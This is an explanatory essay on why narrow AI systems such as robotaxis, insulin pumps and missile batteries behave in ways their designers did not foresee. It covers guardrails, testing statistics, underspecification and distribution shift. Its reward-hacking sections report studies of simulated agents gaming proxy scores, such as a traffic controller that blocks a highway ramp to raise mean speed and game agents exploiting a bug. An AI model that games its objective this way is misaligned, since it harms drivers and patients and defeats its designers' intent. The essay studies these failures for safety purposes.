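# Unexpected behaviour in narrow AI systems with fixed objectives and guardrails

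## Narrow AI systems, their fixed objectives and their guardrails

A narrow AI system does one job in one setting, such as driving a taxi, dosing insulin or tracking missiles. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, takes on whatever task its user types in. The designers of a narrow system give it a fixed objective, which is a goal or score that the system pursues and cannot change in use. They also add guardrails, which are limits meant to keep it safe. With one small job and a set goal, such a system is often a bounded algorithm whose behaviour its designers can know in advance. Sometimes, though, it shows unexpected behaviour, which is behaviour its designers did not intend or foresee, whether or not it breaks the written specification or harms anyone.

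A narrow AI system can pursue only the goal its designers gave it and still behave in ways they did not foresee. Arguments about these systems tend to conflate having no other goal with behaving only as the designers foresaw, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### A robotaxi, an insulin pump and an air-defence battery

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its driving software to produce safe, comfortable and compliant driving. A separate onboard program checks each planned path. Remote staff can advise the car but do not steer it.

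The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, its algorithm raises, lowers or pauses the background flow of insulin, aiming for a glucose level the wearer picks between 110 and 150 mg/dL. The algorithm can deliver at most four times the background rate it has calculated for that wearer, according to the review *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. The US device regulator, the FDA (2025), notes that the wearer can disable the algorithm by switching to a manual mode.

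The Patriot is a mobile battery of radar, computers and interceptor missiles. NATO (2012) describes its job as defending against airborne threats as part of a larger air and missile defence. It fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist Hawley (2017) writes that the US Air Force took over the authority to engage targets after Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and has kept it since.

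*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out the names engineers use for these arrangements. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" if it carries on unless someone intervenes, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene in time. The Patriot's two modes are clear examples of the first two. The wearer of an insulin pump is, for practical purposes, out of the loop while asleep.

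The robotaxi is harder to classify. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their answers, but they do not watch the cars continuously. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, though The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had never happened outside training. Remote help therefore depends largely on the software detecting that it needs help. A person at the scene has more control. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who contacted the company, disengaged the driving system and drove the car away.

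### Three ways to write an objective

Designers can write an objective as rules. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes insulin controllers that use "fuzzy logic", in which the rules copy the reasoning of experienced diabetes practitioners. For example, a rule might be to give more insulin if glucose is high and rising fast.

They can also set it as a cost to minimise. In the version of the Omnipod algorithm that *Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise* covers, the program predicts glucose over the next 60 minutes and picks the dosing that keeps the prediction closest to the target. An hour holds twelve five-minute steps, so a bare-bones version of such a cost (real ones have further terms) is

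$$J(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{12}\left(\hat g_k(u)-g^*\right)^2$$

where $u$ is the planned dosing, $\hat g_k(u)$ the glucose level predicted at step $k$ under that plan, and $g^*$ the target. Five minutes later a new sensor reading arrives and the program does the sum again.

With a target of 120 mg/dL, the formula gives predicted readings of 180 and 60 the same penalty, since both are 60 away from the target. But 180 is an ordinary reading after a meal, while 60 is low enough to be dangerous. The penalty is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want (a healthy patient), and reducing it doesn't always lead to a better outcome for the patient. Designers can reweight the formula or add a separate limit that stops insulin when glucose runs low.

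The last option is to have the system learn its behaviour from data. Waymo's software drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does, and engineers then compress the large trained models into smaller ones that can run on the car. People choose the rewards and the examples, but nobody writes down what the car should do in each situation, which is instead encoded across the numerical weights of a neural network. Learning introduces two problems. The world may differ from the training data (distribution shift), and many different trained models may pass the same tests equally well yet behave differently on the road or in the clinic (underspecification).

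A system with a fixed objective can still change in other ways. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its wearer's background rate with each new pump unit, about every three days, and Waymo retrains its software and releases new versions. Neither system can replace its goal with another. That decision stays with the wearer, the company and the regulator.

### Why fixed code can still surprise its designers

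Scharre writes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", and he counts this as the source of both their reliability and their failures. The code determines the output for every input, but people may not have examined every input. An hour of glucose readings is twelve numbers, and if each can take 300 values, there are about 5 × 10²⁹ possible hours. Most of these are similar enough that testing a sample is sufficient. Problems arise from the dissimilar ones and from conditions that no tester thought of as inputs. Scharre gives the example of a flight of F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line. Everybody knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

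A controller that has worked well for a long time can still behave unexpectedly. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes "bursting" in the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller continually estimates the properties of the machine it controls. While the machine runs smoothly, its signals vary too little to keep those estimates accurate, so the estimates drift until the controller starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signals vary enough to correct the estimates, and the machine runs smoothly again. This happens without any broken part or change of goal, and designers who had watched only the smooth period would have had no warning.

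Scharre says complex systems may still behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but people have no way to confirm that they will under all conditions.

### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a cap on the output, such as the Omnipod's limit of four times the background rate. Insulin controllers often have several such limits. *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, lists ceilings on the delivery rate and on the insulin still active in the body, as well as automatic suspension when glucose is low or falling. The Omnipod also has a setting called HypoProtect that the wearer can switch on, which raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL and restricts delivery, according to *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*.

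A run-time monitor is a separate program, usually simpler than the main one, that watches inputs or outputs and steps in when they cross a limit. Waymo's validation layer does this job by checking every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer is not a simple monitor, however, as Waymo says it is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Waymo also calls the layer independent, but its 2025 account describes one component that generates both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, one error could affect both the trajectories and the check on them. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single condition defeats several guardrails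 at once.

Designers and regulators also restrict a system's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, patients or targets it is approved for. For vehicles, the term is "operational design domain". The FDA review of the Omnipod 5 algorithm, for instance, covered type 1 diabetes from the age of six. If military software can easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner but cannot distinguish an insurgent from a local man carrying a gun for self-defence, the military should certify it only for targeting the missile.

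The last guardrail is a human who must approve the system's output or may object to it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, weakens this guardrail.

### Three kinds of unexpected behaviour

A system can fail to meet its specification, as the F-22's computers did over the Pacific under any plausible reading of what they were supposed to do.

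A narrow AI system can also meet its specification in a way nobody intended. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) collects examples from research, including a program that paused a game to avoid losing. Williams says such a learner "is simply doing what was specified". The program's score was correct, and a tester who checks behaviour against the specification will pass it.

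A narrow AI system can also fail in a known way at an unforeseen time. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation, which was a sensible plan for the odd broken light. Its designers had not foreseen the power cut that hit San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo later told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area at the time.

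These problems call for different responses. Engineers fix the code when a system violates its specification, and change the objective when it finds an unintended solution. A known failure at a bad moment may need neither, only more staff, a narrower operating area or a warning to users.

### Tools with ordinary faults, or accidents that testing cannot remove

One view, which might be called the bounded view, is that narrow systems are tools and their failures are ordinary engineering faults. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper from the US research organisation CNA, applies this view to military systems. He argues that narrow systems perform specific tasks for a specific purpose and lack "will" and "intent", so they are "tools rather than independent actors on the battlefield". If one malfunctions and people die, investigators should proceed as they would with a cruise missile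 or a guided bomb, and the decision-maker is accountable if the fault could have been anticipated. Lewis acknowledges "serious and immediate risks", including attacks on civilians and friendly forces, and accepts that AI systems cannot always be fully predicted. But he argues that armed forces can already manage such risks through testing, training, rules of engagement and legal review.

In their 2016 paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rate safety failures of narrow AI at the same "moderate" level of criticality as failures in cybersecurity. They reserve their alarm for general AI, where a single failure might leave no chance of recovery. Williams repeats the comparison, reasoning that the harm a present-day system can do is limited to the power people put directly in its control. That limit is less reassuring when the system controls a missile battery. The comparison also concerns the severity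 of failures rather than their frequency, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise that an AI designed to do X "will eventually fail to do X".

Scharre holds what might be called the residual view: some failures survive any amount of testing, so that risk can be "reduced but never entirely eliminated". Part of his case is plain arithmetic about software. He cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the good rate it would carry some 2,000 to 10,000 errors. (NASA did drive the count to zero for the space shuttle, but on about 500,000 lines and with enormous labour.)

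Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that parts that each work acceptably can combine in ways nobody anticipated. If the parts are tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads faster than people can react, an accident may be unlikely on any given day but inevitable over a long enough time. He adds that human soldiers make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every other weapon of the same type, so all of them may fail together.

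Lewis and Scharre disagree less than the labels suggest. Neither attributes goals of its own to a narrow system, and both recommend better testing and training. They disagree about faults that nobody could have anticipated. Lewis borrows a comparison with bridges, in which the engineer is responsible for a collapse within the design tolerances, but no one is responsible if conditions exceeded them. Scharre sees the unanticipated cases as the central problem, because operators cannot avoid a failure when they do not know the conditions that cause it.

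Williams reports the argument of Shrivastava and colleagues that an accident's inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is due long after the system has gone out of service. That seems right, and it makes much of the dispute depend on the residual rate, which is how often unexpected behaviour still occurs, per mile, patient or use, once the guardrails are in place. Calculating this rate means dividing the number of failures by the exposure, such as the miles driven, patients treated or hours run. However, Scharre doubts that anyone can accurately predict the rate of such accidents in advance. An average can also hide the difference between a thousand separate mishaps and one flaw that stops a thousand cars.

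### Where "narrow" blurs

It is debatable whether the simplest of these systems are AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker remark that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" counts as narrow AI. The Omnipod's predictive controller and the Patriot's engagement logic, which its makers adapted from a 1970s missile-defence system, are closer to classical control software than to a modern neural network.

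At the other end, general-purpose models have begun to enter narrow systems. Waymo's driving software includes a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which the company trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini. It supplies "hints" about unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the geometry alone would let the car drive past, and the model can contribute a signal to turn round or take another route. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own, so a faster network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data works alongside. (The Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to in Waymo's newest cars is a different thing. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes it as entirely independent of the driving software.)

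The robotaxi is still a narrow system in its task and setting, because it drives within an approved area towards an objective that Waymo set. However, some of the knowledge in one component, a vision-language model, comes from training unrelated to driving. This matters for Lewis's argument, which relies on general AI being absent from the battlefield. Lewis defines general AI partly by its ability to respond to a wide variety of input. The vision-language model gives hints and is not an independent actor, but it has much of that ability, which is why Waymo wants it for scenes the rest of the software has rarely encountered. It can also introduce errors of its own, since models of this type can overlook objects in an image or hallucinate ones that are not there, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

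## How a fixed objective can produce behaviour nobody intended

Even without a bug in its code, a narrow system can surprise its designers for four main reasons. Its proxy objective may not match what they want. Tests may not show which of several behaviours it has learned (underspecification). Conditions in use may differ from the training data (distribution shift). Finally, other drivers, clinicians or machines may respond to the system in ways that change what its actions achieve.

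### A score that comes apart from the aim

Suppose a city controls the self-driving cars on a highway ramp and wants everyone's journey to be short. Journey times are hard to collect, so the city scores the controller on mean speed, which is usually higher when journeys are shorter. Nineteen cars are on the highway at 30 m/s and one is waiting to merge. If all the traffic slows to 25 m/s to let it in, the mean speed is 25 m/s. If the car stays on the ramp, the mean is (19 × 30 + 0) / 20 = 28.5 m/s, so the controller blocks the ramp to get the higher score.

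Over a 3 km stretch, holding the car back saves each of the other nineteen drivers 20 seconds. Once the held car has waited 400 seconds, its loss cancels their combined gain, and any further wait makes the total journey time longer than if everyone had slowed down. The score does not include waiting time, so nothing in it makes the controller release the car at that point.

In the standard notation, a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its return under a reward $R$ is

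$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\big]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many runs under the policy, and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The designers care about the true reward $R$ but train on a proxy $R'$. Training looks for the policy $\pi'$ with the highest $J(\pi',R')$. Since $R$ appears nowhere in that search, $J(\pi',R)$ can be low however high the proxy score is.

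That statement is too broad to be much use, because it also covers proxies that were absurd from the start. (A controller rewarded for long journeys would produce long journeys, and nobody would be surprised.) Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, narrow it down with a base policy $\pi_0$, such as ordinary human driving. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy meets. "Reward hacking" occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would have:

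$$\operatorname{corr}_{\pi_0}(R',R)=r>0\quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi',R)<J(\pi_0,R)$$

This definition explains why sensible designers choose bad scores. They imagine typical behaviour and choose a score that tracks their aim when the system behaves that way. Laidlaw and colleagues checked this for mean speed in a traffic simulator. When the self-driving cars followed a standard model of human driving, higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes. Training then pushed the cars into situations that ordinary drivers rarely create, and the correlation broke down.

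### Traffic and insulin in simulation

The ramp-blocking controller comes from an earlier experiment. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, Covid-19 restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting they defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine in all. They trained the agents on a proxy and scored them on the true reward.

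In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and brake when they get close to the car in front. The agent sets the self-driving cars' acceleration, based on the position and speed of each of those cars and their immediate neighbours. In the insulin simulator, a patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals and wears a noisy glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of readings and doses, then chooses how much insulin to give.

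Some proxies have the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. Others measure the wrong thing, or the right thing in too small an area.

| Setting | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as agents grew? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
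| Traffic | Same | Uses mean speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Covid-19 | Same | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | No | No |
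| Riverraid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in their neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As a check, they also gave the Riverraid agent more training, the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, and the Covid-19 agent more infection tests to work from. Finer control lowered the traffic agent's true reward but left its proxy score about the same. More training raised the Riverraid agent's true reward at first and then reduced it.

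When the score was mean speed, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp instead. The score jumped, but the true reward dropped sharply. There was little sign of this in the results from smaller networks, and a company that extended their trend would have expected the next controller to be slightly better. For a later test, the team used a network with a single layer of four units as its example of a well-behaved controller. After leaving out ambiguous cases, the team labelled 7 of 23 controllers trained on mean speed as problematic.

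Except for mean speed on the ramp, the flawed proxies remained positively correlated with the true reward even after training. A designer therefore cannot rule out unintended behaviour by checking that a proxy usually correlates with the true reward.

In the insulin example, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low glucose but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than was saved on emergency visits. Pan and colleagues priced a visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. They counted the outcome as a failure because they had made cost the true reward, on behalf of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin. Many patients and most doctors would call the same outcome a success, so the verdict depends on whose aim the designers choose as the true reward.

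The researchers built all nine proxies to be wrong, so the five failures don't show how often proxies fail in general. The four flaws that did no harm as the agents grew are at least as informative. Some Riverraid agents also exploited a bug that nobody had planted. They were scored on surviving without shooting, and the bug held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

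### Attempts to repair the reward

One remedy is to keep the trained agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy score, and this penalty grows as the situations the agent gets into diverge from those of a trusted base policy. An agent that parks on the ramp receives the penalty because human drivers rarely do this. The method improved the true reward in all of their test environments, including traffic and insulin.

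Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further and train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have a given correlation $r$ with the proxy. They also prove a lower limit on how much the agent improves on the base policy. With both rewards scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the limit is

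$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)\;\ge\; r\,p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-p^2}$$

where $p$ is the agent's average proxy score and $D$ measures how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy (technically, a chi-squared divergence). Take $p=1$ and $D=2$. With $r=0.9$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46. With $r=0.3$, it is 0.3 − 0.95 = −0.65, so the same rise in the proxy score guarantees nothing. These were the correlations that Liu and colleagues settled on for insulin and traffic respectively, after trying several values.

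Their agents had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw's method and stayed competitive on the true reward. But the limit holds only in situations that sometimes arise under the base policy. The team excluded runs in which an agent left those situations from the average and reported separately how often this happened. These excluded runs are the most relevant to behaviour that designers did not foresee.

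*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, October 2025) describes a method that corrects the flawed reward itself. An agent first trains on the flawed reward. A judge then compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, which for traffic is a rough imitation of human driving, and picks the better run in each pair. A program uses these choices to learn a correction to add to the flawed reward, mainly by marking down what the agent did in the runs it lost. The agent trains again on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

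The team scored agents on a scale where 0 is the performance of the reference policy and 1 is that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Their repaired agents scored above 0 in all four settings tested. The team describes fresh agents trained on the repaired rewards as near-optimal in both traffic and insulin dosing, so the repair closed most of the gap between the reference policy and the agent trained on the true reward. In the insulin setting, health risk was the true reward and cost was the flawed proxy, the reverse of Pan's arrangement. Each round took 361 comparisons in traffic and 1,521 in insulin dosing.

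The result has two limitations. The judge was a program that had access to the true reward, with some random noise added to its choices, whereas a human judge would have to recognise bad behaviour unaided. In insulin dosing, performance also got worse again when an agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the repair process had allowed. The repaired reward was still a proxy for the true one, and with enough training the agent exploited the remaining difference.

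*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes an attempt to get the reward right before running any agent. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of measurable features. A program then makes up pairs of outcomes, such as fewer glucose lows with more insulin and more lows with less insulin, and asks which is better. The answers determine the weight of each feature.

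Each resulting reward was scored on how well it ranked 500 simulated runs, where 1 means the same order as the true reward and 0 means no relation. In insulin dosing, where the aim was to reduce health risk, the reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description scored 0.27, while the new method's reward scored 0.85 from the same description. In traffic, where the aim was to balance speed against safe distances, the directly written reward scored 0.27 and the new method's scored about zero. A far more detailed description raised the new method's score only to 0.20.

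The traffic method did much better, at 0.95, when the stated aim was simply to maximise mean speed, which is the objective that makes cars block the ramp. A method can therefore reproduce what a stakeholder asked for almost perfectly and still pass on the stakeholder's mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train agents on the new rewards. The 500 runs came from agents learning the true reward, so they may contain few of the exploits that an agent would find if it trained on a slightly wrong one.

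Designers can also limit specific harms directly. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, simulated a program that adjusts how much insulin a person injects before meals. A standard learning algorithm often proposed changes that made low glucose more common, even though its reward penalised low glucose. Their alternative has to satisfy

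$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the patient's data, $a(D)$ the treatment that the algorithm picks from it, $g$ the increase in low glucose and $\delta$ the risk of error that the user accepts. If the data cannot support a change with that confidence, the algorithm keeps the old treatment. In 200 trials it never made low glucose more common, and it could usefully improve treatment after three to six months of data. But someone has to choose $g$, and Thomas and colleagues state plainly that their framework does not address harms the user never considered.

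### Different models that pass the same test

With only four cars on the highway, holding the ramp car back gives a mean speed of 4 × 30 / 5 = 24 m/s, while merging gives 25 m/s. A controller that maximises mean speed therefore merges, and so does one that always merges regardless of traffic. The two behave the same in light-traffic tests, and training in light traffic could produce either.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that the same ambiguity affects image-recognition systems close to real products. Engineers usually judge a trained model by its average error on held-back data that resembles the training data. When many models would pass that test, the one that training produces may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the network's starting weights.

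Their medical experiments used models designed for real-world use. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the team trained it ten times, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The ten versions performed almost the same on the standard test of 3,712 images. Their scores varied more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in the training data, and the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new camera. A hospital that bought one of these models could not have used the standard test to tell which kind it had.

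The evidence is weaker for the second model, which classifies skin conditions. Accuracy for some skin types varied more between the ten versions than overall accuracy did. The team tested four skin types, and chance could explain the variation for three of them. The variation looked systematic only for type IV, on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest (p = 0.03), and the team treats these results as exploratory.

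*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found disagreement between models even without a new camera. The team trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. Each combination of image type and network design had a group of 50 models that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, which covered 1,000 of the models, only two could be distinguished from the best model in their group by overall accuracy. Yet models in the same group sometimes disagreed about individual patients. The share of images with at least one dissenting model ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

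The 50% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because an image counts even if only one of the 50 models disagrees, and the breast-ultrasound models had only 546 training images and 156 test images. Whether models are "equally valid" also depends on the test. Lockfisch and colleagues ran a second test that compares models image by image, and for abdominal scans it could distinguish the best model from more than half of the others. More sensitive tests would therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but where it remains, a patient's result can depend on a random number.

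Running several models on each case, and passing it to a doctor unless they all gave the same answer, made predictions more consistent in most of the experiments but left some patients without an automatic answer. It did not help when every model made the same mistake, as happened with some chest X-rays. A hospital that treats agreement between models as proof of correctness would miss those errors.

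Two other papers from 2025 apply the idea to medical models. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* examines a prostate-cancer risk model for cases where the predicted risk moves in the opposite direction from what clinical experience suggests, which average accuracy can hide. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a preliminary workshop paper, adds variation between random seeds to a formula for how often researchers wrongly conclude that one medical-imaging model beats another. If two copies of the same model can differ significantly because of their random seeds, a significant difference between two designs is weaker evidence that one design is better.

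### Conditions that differ from the training data

Distribution shift often accompanies underspecification, but their effects differ. Models from the same training process should all fail in roughly the same way if the shift is the only cause, but some perform better than others if underspecification also contributes.

An experiment by D'Amour and colleagues on everyday photographs shows the effects of both shift and underspecification. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, which named the right object in an average of 75.9% of ordinary test images, with a standard deviation between copies of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% because of the shift, and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points because of underspecification. The shift did far more damage, and choosing the best of the 50 copies would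 have recovered little of the lost accuracy.

A larger classifier trained on much more data dropped from 86.2% to 55.5% accuracy on the same pixelated images, and its copies differed by 0.8 points. The extra data and bigger network reduced both the drop in accuracy and the differences between copies, but didn't eliminate either.

Sometimes a system's own success changes the data it receives. D'Amour and colleagues discuss an earlier study of a skin-cancer classifier that had come to rely on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was a good sign of cancer in the training images, and using it was the right way to minimise error on them. In a clinic, the program is supposed to help before the doctor has decided, when there may be no ink. Every well-trained copy would share the fault, and relying on ink would improve its score on a test set with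 the same markings.

In reward hacking, the system also changes the conditions it operates in. Mean speed tracks journey time under ordinary driving, but the controller's training moves the traffic away from ordinary driving. More data on human drivers would not have warned the designers, because human drivers do not usually stop on the ramp to keep the highway fast. The loss of accuracy when a medical model moves to a new hospital is simpler, because the patients and equipment there differ regardless of what the model does.

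### Other drivers, clinicians and machines

Blocking the ramp scores higher than merging only because of how the other drivers behave. If the highway traffic could make room by slowing to 29 m/s, merging would give a mean speed of 29 m/s, above the 28.5 m/s from blocking, and the same controller with the same score would let the car in. The designers couldn't tell from the code alone whether the controller will block the ramp, because that depends on how hard other drivers brake.

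In Pan and colleagues' simulator, the other drivers follow a fixed formula. Real drivers might sound their horns, drive around the stopped car or avoid that ramp the next day. Some of these reactions would reveal the problem sooner, while others would create problems that would not appear in the simulator. Effects can also spread beyond what anyone measures. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

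Doctors and the program can influence each other. The ink on the skin was a doctor's judgement that became part of the program's input. Once the program is in use, its output can influence doctors' diagnoses through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. If the hospital later retrains the program on those diagnoses, the program may learn partly from its own earlier answers, and agreement between doctor and program will then overstate how often either is right.

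Machines of the same type can affect each other by doing the same thing at once. One Waymo car asking remote staff about a dark traffic signal causes no trouble, but if hundreds ask during a power cut, many could be left waiting, a delay that testing a single car would not reveal.

### Simulated agents and real products

Defenders of the bounded view can fairly reply that researchers trained the traffic and insulin agents in simulators, with deliberately wrong scores and without a product's guardrails. A company testing a real ramp controller would see a car standing still for several minutes and change the score. The Omnipod's capped formula also leaves much less room for strange strategies than the simulated insulin agents had.

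The reply works best for failures that people can see. People will notice a car stopped on a ramp, but they can't tell that a retinal model will misjudge images from next year's camera until that camera is in use. Guardrails also have to match the failure. A monitor that only checks for collisions will not flag a stopped car, and a cap on insulin cannot help a patient whose controller saves money by giving too little. The reply is weaker still against the medical-imaging experiments, where the training methods were close to those used for real products and the standard test itself was at fault.

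The experiments show that an agent whose only goal is its score can do something its designers did not intend. The traffic results also show that a larger network can change its strategy abruptly, so good behaviour by one version of a system is limited evidence that the next will behave well. This matters for companies such as Waymo, which regularly retrain and replace their software.

These studies don't show how often any of this happens in deployed systems. None of the simulated agents had passed a regulator's review, and none of the studies counted failures per mile driven or patient treated. The mechanisms are also hard to identify in field reports. One robotaxi recall notice attributes a fault to wrong priorities between hazards, which sounds like a misweighted objective, but an ordinary programming error could produce the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, an investigator would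 need the training score and the test results as well as a record of what the car did.

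## What testing and mathematical proof can show about rare failures

The simulated controllers blocked a highway ramp often enough for researchers to notice. A product on sale has normally passed its tests, so any remaining unexpected behaviour is probably rare. Testers then have to draw conclusions from a long run in which nothing went wrong, which supports weaker claims than most people would expect.

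### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A clean run can't show that $p$ is zero, because an unreliable system may have been lucky. It can only rule out values of $p$ so high that a clean run would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the highest failure rate that survives is the solution of

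$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure, and about 0.3% after 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone cannot show that.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same fleet could show that its rates were no higher than those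 of human drivers after two months without a reported injury (3.9 million miles) and one month without a reported crash (1.6 million miles).

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. A fleet ten times safer would pass about three times in four. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer still, and safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, the test would need 215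 billion miles.

Fleets have grown since then. Driving around the clock at the pace RAND assumed, Waymo's roughly 3,000 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in about five months, and the company has already passed 200 million driverless miles. But those vehicles carry paying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before it put the public in the cars.

The calculation also treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk. When the power failed in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars met the same problem on the same evening, and a million uneventful miles on other evenings would have been little help in predicting it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses the case of an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent.

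### Why an update weakens the evidence from earlier miles

A software update changes $p$ by an unknown amount. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death but releases ten versions of its software during that time, each driven for 27.5 million miles. Pooling the miles gives an upper bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, while counting only the current version gives 10.9, ten times the human rate. The stricter count is the safe one unless the company can argue that the versions are alike, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testing the same software version that the reliability claim covers.

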